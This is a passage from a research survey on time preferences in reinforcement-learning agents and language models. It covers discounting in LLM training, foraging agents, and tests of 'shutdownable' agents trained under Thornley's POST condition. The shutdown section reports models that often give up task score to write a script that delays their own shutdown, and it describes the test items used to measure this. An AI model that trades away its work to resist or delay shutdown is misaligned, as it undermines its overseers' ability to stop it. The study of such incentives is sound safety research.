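Neither difficulty arises in the usual training of language models, because each response has a beginning and an end and, as Yang and colleagues report, nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. Researchers rarely try other values. When γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, every token gets the same return, whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000. With γ below 1, a longer response would earn less for the same answer.

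Developers can still create a preference for finishing sooner without changing γ. Yang and colleagues describe one method, ThinkPrune, that gives no reward to responses longer than a set number of tokens and gradually tightens the limit. Another, DAPO, deducts more reward the further a response runs past a threshold. A hard limit works like a discount function that equals 1 until a fixed deadline and 0 afterwards. This is one of the time-consistent patterns that Lattimore and Hutter's theorem allows, so a model that learned it perfectly would finish sooner without reversing its plans.

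### Experiments with discounted reasoning

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a discount factor γ below 1 could shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. They prove that if answers are simply right or wrong and there are finitely many policies, then when γ is below 1 but close enough to it, the best policies under discounting are the most accurate ones and, among those, the ones that take the fewest steps when they succeed.

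The threshold can be very close to 1. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 200 tokens and another is right 89% of the time after 100. If γ is 0.999 per token, the first has a discounted value of 0.90 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or 0.74, and the second 0.89 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.81, so the less accurate policy has the higher value. The more accurate policy has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9999.

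In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They did not discount the reward for correct formatting or count the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by about 0.5% to 1.0%, because the models sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalized large changes to the policy, because the policy could otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

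The models were trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table compares models trained with and without discounting on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Test and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ below 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
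| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

Responses became 13% to 22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, gave 14% to 43% shorter responses on four other sets of mathematics problems, and their accuracy changed by −1.2 to +10 points. The larger gains are uncertain because some of these sets are small. For example, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 14% to 19% on the 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, a gain of fewer than two correct answers.

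The accuracy also matched partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. Among the settings that matched or beat undiscounted training accuracy, they reported the one with the shortest responses. They then measured it on separate evaluation runs, so the reduction in tokens is real, but an arbitrary γ below 1 would not necessarily do as well. When they varied γ for a smaller model, lower values reliably shortened its responses but could also reduce its accuracy.

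Discounting did more damage in a task that required many separate actions. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on AppWorld, where an agent uses simulated apps to carry out requests such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and turning off the others. The method reruns the task's checks after every turn of tool use and rewards the agent for any increase in the share of checks passed. It also gives each turn credit for the final success, multiplied by γ once for each remaining turn. With γ = 0.95, the first turn gets 63% of the full credit in a successful 10-turn attempt, but only 38% in a successful 20-turn attempt.

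Ma and colleagues compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 for both ProCredit and an earlier method, GiGPO. They gave GiGPO the same progress rewards as ProCredit. The percentages are the share of ordinary test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
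| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% | 57.0% | 74.4% |

Discounting lowered ProCredit's scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points as model size increased. The smallest difference could be due to chance, since scores varied by several points between runs. The discounted 4- and 9-billion-parameter models took 9% and 20% fewer turns than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and the lost successes were mostly on medium and hard tasks. Ma and colleagues call the effect a "length tax" and argue that it removes steps those tasks require.

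These results fit the theory of Ayoub and colleagues. They looked for a γ mild enough to remove only surplus reasoning, while GiGPO's default of 0.95 per turn was strong enough to make models give up some successes to finish faster. The tasks also differ, since a model can often shorten a mathematical explanation and still reach the answer, but it can't turn off three alarms without changing three settings.

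The value of γ is also a poor measure of how strongly training favours short answers. The usual form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of two correct answers, of 100 and 200 tokens. With γ = 0.9999, their rewards are 0.990 and 0.980, and with γ = 0.99 they are 0.366 and 0.134. After the division, each answer's score is the same in both cases, positive for the shorter answer and negative for the longer one. The value of γ matters more when the group also contains wrong answers, because it then determines how a long correct answer compares with a wrong one. ProCredit doesn't divide its turn-by-turn credit by the group's standard deviation.

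In both experiments, training taught the models to finish sooner, but delay was measured in tokens or turns, not days. Scheduling a payment for next month takes one turn, just like paying immediately. Neither experiment tested whether a model would keep to a plan it had made, so the results show how discounting affects speed but not whether the models are time consistent.

### Agents trained from scratch

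Language models already have habits from their training on text, so agents that start with random behaviour test more cleanly what reward alone does. The best evidence comes from older work on foraging. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) placed agents in a simulated field with two patches of food. A patch gave 1/30 of a point of reward on the first step, and the reward fell by about 1% with each further step there. Entering one patch restored the other to its full reward. The agent received no reward while travelling, so it had to decide when the current patch's reward had fallen far enough to justify leaving.

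The standard rule in biology for when a forager should leave a patch is the marginal value theorem. To maximize its long-run rate of reward, the forager should leave when the patch's current reward per step falls below the average across the whole environment, including travel. An agent that discounts future rewards should stay longer, because leaving gives up a small immediate reward for larger ones after a journey. The agents in this experiment travelled for about 58 steps between patches, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, for example, a reward 58 steps away keeps only 56% of its value.

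Wispinski and colleagues trained twelve agents, three with each of four discount factors (γ), and tested them with the patches 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres from the starting point. The agents stayed longer when the patches were further apart, as animals do. They left an average of 15.8 steps later than would be optimal without discounting, though agents with a γ closer to 1 overstayed less. The average difference from the optimal leaving time for each agent's own γ was only 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8, and was not statistically significant.

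These agents' behaviour therefore came close to the time preference their designers had specified. However, the test favoured the prediction, because all the test distances were within the range used in training and the choice of when to leave affected reward in every episode. With only twelve agents, an average error of a few steps could also have gone undetected, and the agents seemed to leave slightly early or late depending on the distance. The agents had no way to commit in advance to a leaving time, so the experiment could not have detected a preference reversal.

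An agent can learn successfully and still have inconsistent time preferences if its designer builds them in. In the hyperbolic agent of Fedus and colleagues, training makes each set of values consistent with its own discount factor γ, but it never compares the combined agent's plan at one step with its choice at a later one, so preference reversals produce no error signal.

Fedus and colleagues justify hyperbolic discounting by assuming that each episode may be cut short, at a risk that the environment draws anew for each episode and the agent does not know. They show that every policy has the same value in this environment as in one without the risk but with a matching discount function. Hyperbolic weights can therefore be correct at the first step, but an agent that restarts the discount curve at a later step ignores the evidence about the risk that its survival so far provides.

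Fedus et al. (2019) found that learning values for many time horizons at once often improved on Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, even when the agent did not act on hyperbolic preferences. Better scores from this kind of training are therefore not evidence that hyperbolic preferences are useful.

Training can also make an agent more far-sighted than its γ implies. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They used a game in which an agent's action affects its reward on the next step, much like a prisoner's dilemma against its future self. Suppose, for illustration, that defecting earns 1 extra point now but loses 2 points on the next step. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, because its objective leaves out the later loss.

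Some learners nevertheless cooperated when the researchers added an outer training process that regularly replaced the weaker learners in a population with copies of the stronger ones. This process compared learners over many steps, so it favoured those that cooperated, even though each learner's own updates ignored the future. Some agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also failed the test. Both kinds passed when the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that they no longer benefited from their own earlier actions.

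This is an example of Grace's pressure from selection procedures, and it means a designer who wants a short-sighted agent cannot rely on γ = 0. Developers of language models also select among training runs and settings, often by results on long tasks. Their choices could favour patience that the training objective does not reward, though the small-game experiment does not show how strong this effect would be.

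### When an early stop is impatient

To tell from an agent's choices whether training has made it impatient, we need to know how long it should have waited. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) give a simple rule in *Why wait?*. The agent should keep waiting as long as the reward's proportional growth rate is higher than the agent's discount rate, and collect when the two are equal. For example, if a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount every step, its proportional growth rate after τ steps is 1/τ. An agent with a discount rate of 5% per step should then collect after 20 steps, and one with a rate of 10% after 10.

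The rule also shows why an observer cannot infer an agent's discount rate from its waiting time alone. Suppose a reward's growth rate starts at 20% per step and falls steadily, reaching 5% after about 14 steps. An agent that discounts at 5% should collect at that point. Suppose the reward's growth is also uncertain, and a second agent does not discount but dislikes risk. With a variance of 0.05 per step and a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the second agent subtracts 2 × 0.05/2, or 5 percentage points, from the growth rate to account for risk, so it also collects after about 14 steps. An observer who ignored the risk would conclude that both agents discounted at 5%. More generally, Tannira and Bettencourt point out that slower growth in rewards is indistinguishable from steeper discounting.

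In the foraging task, an impatient agent stays in a patch too long because the immediate reward is there. The 15.8 extra steps therefore indicate impatience, though they could be mistaken for patience. The comparison also depends on the travel time and on how fast the patch runs out, since both change the best time to leave.

Discounting can also change what an agent learns. In an example from Tannira and Bettencourt, an agent can take a safe option that gives a known reward every time or try a risky one that either always gives 1 or always gives 0. Suppose the safe option gives 0.6 and the risky one has a 20% chance of being good. Trying the risky option once loses 0.4 points on average compared with the safe one, but if it is good, the agent gains an extra 0.4 points on every later turn. An agent that chooses optimally for its discount factor γ will try the risky option if γ is 0.9 but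 not if γ is 0.5. The agent with γ = 0.5 never learns whether the risky option is good, so its discount factor also limits the experience that training could use to correct it.

Tannira and Bettencourt write that reinforcement learning makes agents impatient by design. That is true of the foraging agents, but not of most language models, which developers train with γ = 1. For a language model, Tannira and Bettencourt's rule compares γ with the gain from further reasoning. If γ is 0.9999 per token, another 100 tokens are worth producing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than about 1% of its current value, for example from 80% to above 80.8%. If γ is 1, any increase is enough.

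A well-trained model with a single discount factor γ could stop after 50 tokens on an easy problem, where further reasoning would not improve its answer, and continue for 2,000 on a hard one. To decide whether a short answer reflects impatience, a researcher would first need to measure how accuracy on that kind of problem rises with the length of the model's reasoning.

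## Agents trained to have no preference between shorter and longer runs

An agent with a single discount factor can rank any two runs of a task, however much they differ in length. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that rank runs of equal length but have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. Such preferences violate completeness, a standard coherence condition, so experiments with these agents test whether reward can instil a time preference that the condition rules out.

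Training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs is meant to keep them from resisting shutdown. An agent that prefers longer runs has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers shorter runs might misbehave to get itself switched off. Earlier theorems suggest that agents with complete preferences will often have one of these incentives, because if they are indifferent between a short run and a long one, any improvement to either breaks the tie.

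### Gaps and ties

Thornley calls his condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, up to shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if:

- it has a preference between many pairs of runs of the same length, and
- it lacks a preference between every pair of runs of different lengths.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

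Suppose an agent chooses at random between collecting a coin worth 2 before shutdown and pressing a button that gives it more time to collect a coin worth 4. If it were indifferent between these options, raising the second coin's value to 5 would make it always press the button. An agent that satisfies POST would keep choosing at random even if that coin were worth 4,000. But it would always choose a coin worth 5 over one worth 4 if both required the longer run. No utility function fits these choices, because the short run would need the same utility as two long runs whose utilities differ.

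Having no preference between shorter and longer runs doesn't necessarily leave an agent open to money pumps. Under POST, an agent can also discount rewards within a run, and so prefer to finish its work early, without preferring runs that end early.

### From certain runs to gambles

Outside a simple game, an agent can rarely choose the length of its run. It can usually only change the odds of an early or late shutdown, and POST does not cover choices between odds. An agent could choose at random between a guaranteed short run and a guaranteed long one, but maximize its expected score whenever chance was involved. It would satisfy POST and still give up some reward to delay shutdown.

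Thornley therefore needs further conditions. He uses three of them, which he expects capable agents to meet, to extend POST to lotteries. The agent then has preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to the same set of run lengths. POST and his other conditions then imply what he calls Neutrality, which applies to any two lotteries, X and Y, that give some chance to all the same lengths. If the agent prefers X to Y given one of those lengths, and likes X at least as much as Y given each of the others, it always chooses X.

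In one example from a later test on language models, a model has to summarize a legal case for a score out of 10. It can leave the shutdown odds unchanged or spend effort on a script that makes a late shutdown more likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.50 |

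An agent that maximized its expected score would write the script, but an agent that satisfies Neutrality must not, because the script lowers its score by 2 points no matter when shutdown occurs.

Thornley also proves a stronger version, Neutrality+, which covers options that are better at one length and worse at another. If u(X | l) is the utility of X given a run of length l, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

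Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where both sums run over the possible lengths. The probabilities of the lengths have dropped out. If utility equals score, leaving the odds alone is worth 3 + 9 = 12 and writing the script 1 + 7 = 8.

An agent that maximizes the sum of its scores in short and long runs does not respond to evidence about how long it will run. Suppose it could lower its short-run score from 3 to 2 and raise its long-run score from 9 to 11. The sum rises from 12 to 13, so it makes the change even if it is 99% sure of an early shutdown, when its expected score falls from 3.06 to 2.09. Different utility scales could give short runs more weight, but that weight would still be fixed in advance.

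Neutrality applies only when an agent must give up something it values to change the odds of a shorter or longer run. If an agent could delay its shutdown without giving anything up, neutrality would allow it to delay or not. The argument that neutral agents will accept shutdown therefore also requires that they lose something they value by resisting.

### How the reward favours random choice

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train agents to satisfy POST. They call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The discount depends on repetition, not delay, and works as follows:

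1. The agent plays the same environment many times in a series. It cannot see or remember which run lengths it chose earlier.
2. After each play, the designer divides the agent's score c by m, the best score possible for a run of that length. Collecting 2 out of 2 on a short run and 4 out of 4 on a long run both give 1, so long runs have no built-in advantage.
3. The designer multiplies the result by a factor that is smaller the more often the agent has already chosen that length.

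On play number i, the reward is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier plays that had the chosen length, and k is the number of lengths available. Since (i − 1)/k is the average number of earlier plays per length, the exponent measures how far the chosen length is ahead of the average. The factor is below 1 for an overused length and above 1 for a neglected one.

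Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used λ = 0.9 and series of 32 plays. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent always collects the best coin. On its first play it earns 1. On its second it earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, for repeating the first length and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05, for switching. An agent that never switches earns only 0.20 on its last play. The totals over the whole series are:

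| Way of choosing the length | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 15.9 |
| Each length with probability one half | 32.7 on average |
| Alternate between the two | 32.9 |

Alternating gives the highest reward, but the agent has to know what it did last time. Otherwise, the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that, in any series of more than one play, a policy that maximizes expected DReST reward must spread its choices evenly over the available lengths and get the best possible score at each.

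The agents were trained with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, because standard methods that pick the action with the highest learned value can't learn to choose at random. Calculating m exactly can take a great deal of computation in a large environment, but a rough estimate is enough to keep the agent's choice of run length partly random.

### Two scores

The researchers measure the results with two scores. The Neutrality score shares its name with Thornley's condition but measures only how random the choice of length is. It is the entropy of that choice,

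−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 79–21 split about 0.74, a 90–10 split 0.47, and a fixed choice 0.

The Usefulness score is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length of its run:

Σ Pr(l) × (expected score at length l) / (best possible expected score at length l).

Suppose an agent in the two-coin world presses the button half the time. On short runs it always collects the coin worth 2. On long runs it collects the coin worth 4 90% of the time and the coin worth 2 otherwise, for an average of 3.8 out of 4. Its Usefulness score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975.

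This score does not reward an agent for choosing the more valuable run length. An agent that always presses the button and takes the 4-point coin scores 1 and averages 4 points per run. An agent that presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin it can reach also scores 1, but it averages only 3 points per run.

### Results in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first trained agents on small grids with coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best reachable coin is worth 2 on the short run and 3 on the long one. Agents trained with DReST learned both to vary the length of their runs and to collect the best coin reachable in each, and they didn't need many more runs to learn this than agents with an ordinary reward. But each agent trained on only one grid, so the experiment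 could not show whether the behavior carries over to new situations.

Cullen and colleagues tested that with neural networks trained on 976 grids and tested on 200 others. No test grid was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training grid. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with a default reward equal to the value of the coins collected. The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these averages over five training runs:

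| Agent | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The default agents always chose the same length in a given grid. Ordinary reward therefore pushed them towards definite preferences about length, as people who expect training to produce coherence would predict, but changing the reward was enough to prevent this.

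The DReST agents were also 11% and 17% more useful than the default agents on new grids, although the default agents did better on the training grids. The researchers suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting, as other sources of randomness do in training. However, the agents' choices were not fully random. An average score of 0.75 could come from choosing one length about four times in five on every grid, or from even splits on some grids and lopsided ones on others.

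### Results in language models

The first version of the paper, in April 2026, reported a Neutrality score of 0.96 for a language model. The researchers later found that the order in which they listed the options had partly caused some of their language-model results. They replaced the earlier models, which included Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with four others of 8 to 20 billion parameters. They also shuffled the options and let the models reason briefly before answering.

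Each of the 2,048 training prompts describes a task and asks the model to choose when shutdown comes. Most also let it choose how good its work will be. In one prompt, the model can produce an analysis scoring 5 or 3 if shutdown comes after 50,000 steps, or one scoring 9 or 7 if it comes after 100,000. Under POST, it should choose at random between the 5 and the 9 and never pick the 3 or the 7. The model answered each prompt 32 times. Because these answers had no natural order, the researchers averaged the DReST reward over every possible order.

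On 500 prompts about kinds of tasks not used in training, the DReST models had Neutrality scores of 0.65 to 0.88, while models trained on the ordinary reward scored 0.02 to 0.06. Qwen3-14B, the only model with much randomness before training, fell from 0.23 to 0.03 under the ordinary reward. The DReST scores understate the models' neutrality, because the researchers estimated each score from eight answers, and a fair coin would average only about 0.90 on that measure. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above for every DReST model. Nearly all the randomness remained when the options stayed in the same order, so it didn't come mainly from changes in their order, which was a flaw in the earlier results.

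The researchers then gave the models 500 choices like the legal summary, where a model could give up points to make a late shutdown more likely. The models had trained only on choices with guaranteed outcomes, so this tested whether POST would extend to gambles. A second set of 300 prompts used smaller gains in expected score, from 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows how often models gave up points.

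| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary reward | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST lowered the rate at which every model gave up reward to shift the odds between shorter and longer runs, compared with both the ordinary reward and the same model before training. But Neutrality requires a rate of zero, and on the main test all four DReST models still did this about two-thirds of the time or more. They had learned much of what POST requires when outcomes are certain, but only a little of what Thornley derives from it for gambles. Either the models had not learned POST firmly enough or they don't meet the other conditions in his proof.

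Several controls suggest that training did not simply make every choice more random. When influencing shutdown raised the score at one length and lowered it at neither, DReST models still influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time. When it lowered the expected score as well as the score at each length, they did so only 3% to 8% of the time. Uniform extra randomness would have moved these rates much closer to 50%. It also could not have moved Qwen3-14B's rate on the small-gain test past 50%, from 62.1% before training to 44.6% after. Granite's 48.3% is weaker evidence because its rate varied by about 7 points between training runs. Raising the randomness of the untrained Qwen model's answers barely changed its rate, but no setting made the model as random as DReST did.

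An agent that satisfies Neutrality would refuse to pay, however large the gain. The researchers built the small-gain test after noticing that DReST had its largest effect when the gain was small. That pattern fits models that now need a larger gain before they pay better than it fits models that have stopped comparing lengths.

### Does random choice mean no preference?

Under Thornley's definition, choosing between two runs at random is enough to show that an agent lacks a preference between them. It is weaker evidence that the agent lacks a preference in the ordinary sense, because choosing at random is also the best way to earn DReST reward. An agent that wanted only that reward would have complete preferences over totals, and it would still randomize because doing so earns a total of 32.7 rather than 15.9. Similarly, good rock-paper-scissors players choose at random because they want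 to win.

The two explanations predict different behavior outside training. An agent seeking DReST reward would start alternating if it could see its earlier choices, and would have no reason to randomize in a choice it knew would never count towards a series. An agent with a real gap could keep choosing either length. The experiments did not include these cases.

The test in which the agent gives up points for influence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Suppose the legal summary were one of 32 plays under DReST. Writing the script earns only 1 of the 3 points available after an early shutdown and 7 of the 9 available after a late one. An agent that always refused to write it would earn about 31.5 in total DReST reward, and one that always wrote it about 17.2. Both a reward-seeking agent and a neutral one would therefore refuse.

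Random choice could also reflect indifference. If an agent valued each run by the share it achieved of the best score for that length, the best short run and the best long run would both be worth 1, and the agent might choose between them at random. The prompts with four options can't rule this out, because they always include the better version of each run. A tester could tell the model the best possible score for each length, then offer only the weaker short run and the better long one. An indifferent agent would always take the long run, while an agent with a preferential gap would still choose at random.

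The explanation matters for shutdown only if it changes what the agents do later, but it matters for coherence because it determines what kind of counterexample they provide. Reward certainly produced a pattern of choices among single runs that ignores large differences in score between lengths. But like the constraints Barrington describes, this pattern was itself rewarded, so the agents lost no reward by following it during training. A developer who selected among trained agents by their total score would select against it.

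### The price of ignoring length

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this loss of total score a serious drawback. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying their taxes, they would be better off having kept the money. This reasoning fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent that does its best at each length overlooks that it could achieve more by changing the length.

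In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent will often press it to collect both coins on the grid, while a DReST agent presses it only half the time. Both get the maximum score for Usefulness. The DReST agent can fall short of the ordinary agent by any number of points, since the designer can put any number of coins within reach of the longer run. In the two-coin world, if the coin on the long run were worth 400 instead of 4, the DReST agent would average 201 points and the ordinary agent 400.

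As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. In their October update, they leave the matter to future experiments and cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can also be useful in the everyday sense. Thornley argues in part that real choices involve gambles, where a neutral agent takes the odds of shutdown as given and does its best at every run length, rather than choosing at random between a good result and a poor one.

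That answers the coin example but not the general objection. Suppose a legal summary would score 90 after a late shutdown without the script and 88 with it. Writing the script would raise the expected score from 33.45 to 66.25, but a neutral agent would still refuse because the script lowers the score by 2 points at each length. A defender could reply that people should decide how long an agent runs, and that they can extend a valuable run themselves. The loss is then largest when nobody is available to extend the run.

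Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary. The theorem that motivates Thornley's proposal concerns agents that nobody has asked to shut down. A request gives the agent evidence that carrying on may do harm, and an agent that cares what people want has a further reason to comply. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He argues that anyone who expects agents to resist even urgent requests must explain why the agents would misunderstand human wishes so badly or care so little about them.

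Supporters of POST describe it as a failsafe that should work even if training has given the agent bad goals, since it restricts only how the agent compares runs of different lengths. A reply in the online discussion of the October version concedes that POST would not stop an agent from creating helpers if that looked worthwhile at every run length. To work as a failsafe, POST must also be easier to instil than good goals. Thornley expects it to be, because the condition is simple and developers can easily observe how long a run lasts, but he and his colleagues have not yet compared how hard the two are to instil.

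## How language models choose between sooner and later rewards

Cullen and colleagues deliberately trained models to have a particular attitude to the length of a run. Developers rarely do this, so any attitude most language models have to delay comes from the text they learned to predict and from rewards given for other things. Researchers have mostly measured this attitude with questionnaires borrowed from economics and psychology, in which the model chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later.

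### The shape of the discount curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated a model's discount curve by asking it to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $1,250 after a year, the discount function at one year is 1,000/1,250, or 0.8.

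They then tested whether an exponential or a hyperbolic curve fitted these points better. Long delays matter most for this comparison. If both curves equal 0.8 after a year, they are almost identical after a month, but after five years the exponential agent requires $3,052 and the hyperbolic agent only $2,250. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Among the models tested, larger ones fitted the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse.

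Mazeika and colleagues excluded models from the main analysis if their answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend with size covers only the remaining models. They also compared only two curve shapes, and other kinds of agent can look hyperbolic. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially at 5% a year but also wants a flat $20 for any wait. To give up $1,000 now, it needs $1,024 after a month, an annual rate of 33%, or $1,296 after five years, an annual rate of 5.3%. Its discount rate therefore seems to fall as the delay grows, although it stays at 5%.

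Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the hyperbolic shape that large models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone doesn't show this, because a hyperbolic curve can be very steep. With k = 1 per month, a reward five years away keeps less than 2% of its value, while it would keep 78% for an agent that discounts exponentially at 5% a year. A curve measured on one date also can't show whether a model would abandon a plan to wait.

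Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) expressed patience as a yearly interest rate in *EconEvals*. They told 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. Each model answered 240 of these questions 20 times, with the options in reverse order half the time. They then assigned each model the interest rate at which perfectly consistent choices would most closely match its own. A reliability score measures how close that match is, from 1 for a perfect match down to about 0.5 for a model that chooses at random or always takes the first option listed.

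The researchers also checked whether the models could apply a rate when given one. For example, at 7% a year with continuous compounding, $100 now is worth $107.25 in a year, so a model should refuse to wait for $106 or $107 and agree to wait for $108 or $109. The 15 models that took this test answered 94% to 100% of the questions correctly, so poor arithmetic explains little of the variation in the main experiment. The table shows some of the results.

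| Model | Implied yearly rate | Reliability | Correct with a stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 97% |

All 16 implied rates fell between 3.8% and 11.4%, and newer models tended to be more reliable. Adding an irrelevant detail to the prompt, the user's name, made little difference. Across 36 names, differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in implied rates, and the names for 0.3%.

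These rates look like sensible financial advice, and may be only that. Someone who can save and borrow at 5% should discount future payments at 5%, however impatient they are to spend the money. If a model reasons this way for a user, its answers reflect the return it thinks money can earn rather than how much it cares about delay. Fish and colleagues leave open how well the implied rates apply in other contexts.

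The high reliability scores are compatible with the hyperbolic result. They measure how well a single rate, and so an exponential discount function, fits all four delays, but a moderate departure from exponential discounting would barely lower them. A model with a discount rate of 5% a year should wait a month only for at least $100.42, and one with a rate of 10% only for at least $100.84. These two models would answer only 4 of the 50 one-month questions differently. A model's annual rate could therefore be twice as high over a month as over a year, and the model could still score well. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 at each delay but 0.84 overall, partly because its rate was higher over one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that it may have allowed for the inconvenience of waiting, much like the agent that requires a flat $20.

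The size of the discount also varies widely between studies. The values of k that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found imply that $100 today is worth as much to their small models as roughly $129 to $178 in six months, and as much to a typical person as $334. The rates in *EconEvals* put the equivalent at $102 to $106. Both studies found patient models, but the small models' implied interest rates are far above what banks pay. Model size could explain the gap, and so could the task, which was answering a psychological questionnaire in one study and advising a user in the other. Because the studies differ in both respects, comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

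### Telling a model to be patient

Names hardly affected the implied rates, but instructions about time can have a large effect. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount in one week that fell from 20 cents in the first choice to 13 in the last. The model had to reply with only the number of the first question where it preferred to wait, so a lower number means more patience.

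The researchers converted the answers into discount factors for the three extra weeks, on a scale from 0.62 to 0.95. They then told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how far its average discount factor moved. The largest possible shift was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. Some models moved in the opposite direction from the instruction, including GPT-4o, which discounted more when told to be future-oriented.

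The same two models also became less patient when told they were living through a national disaster and more patient when told they were a finance minister. None of the models gave systematically different answers for people in Iran, the United States and Europe.

This test can show whether a model follows an instruction, but it is a poor measure of how patient the model is without one. The most patient score available, a discount factor of 0.95 over three weeks, corresponds to an interest rate of about 143% a year. Any model with a rate like those in *EconEvals* would take 20 cents in four weeks over 19 cents in one week, and so switch at the second question. Mazyaki and colleagues criticise Grok-3 and Google's Gemma for giving the same answer in every trial, but if that answer was the second question, it was correct for any ordinary interest rate. One of the explanations they print is for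 choosing the seventh question, which means turning down 20 cents in four weeks for 15 cents in one week and implies a yearly rate above 14,000%.

The list also has only one pair of delays, one week and four weeks, so it can't distinguish a hyperbolic discount curve from an exponential one. All discount functions with the same ratio of weights at those two delays produce the same answers.

### GPT-4o in three experiments

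All three studies tested GPT-4o, and their results look hard to reconcile. Mazeika and colleagues found that its choices followed a smooth hyperbolic curve. Fish and colleagues found that its choices implied a rate of 6.7%, with fairly good reliability. Mazyaki and colleagues found its answers to the same question so scattered that they compared it to a random number generator.

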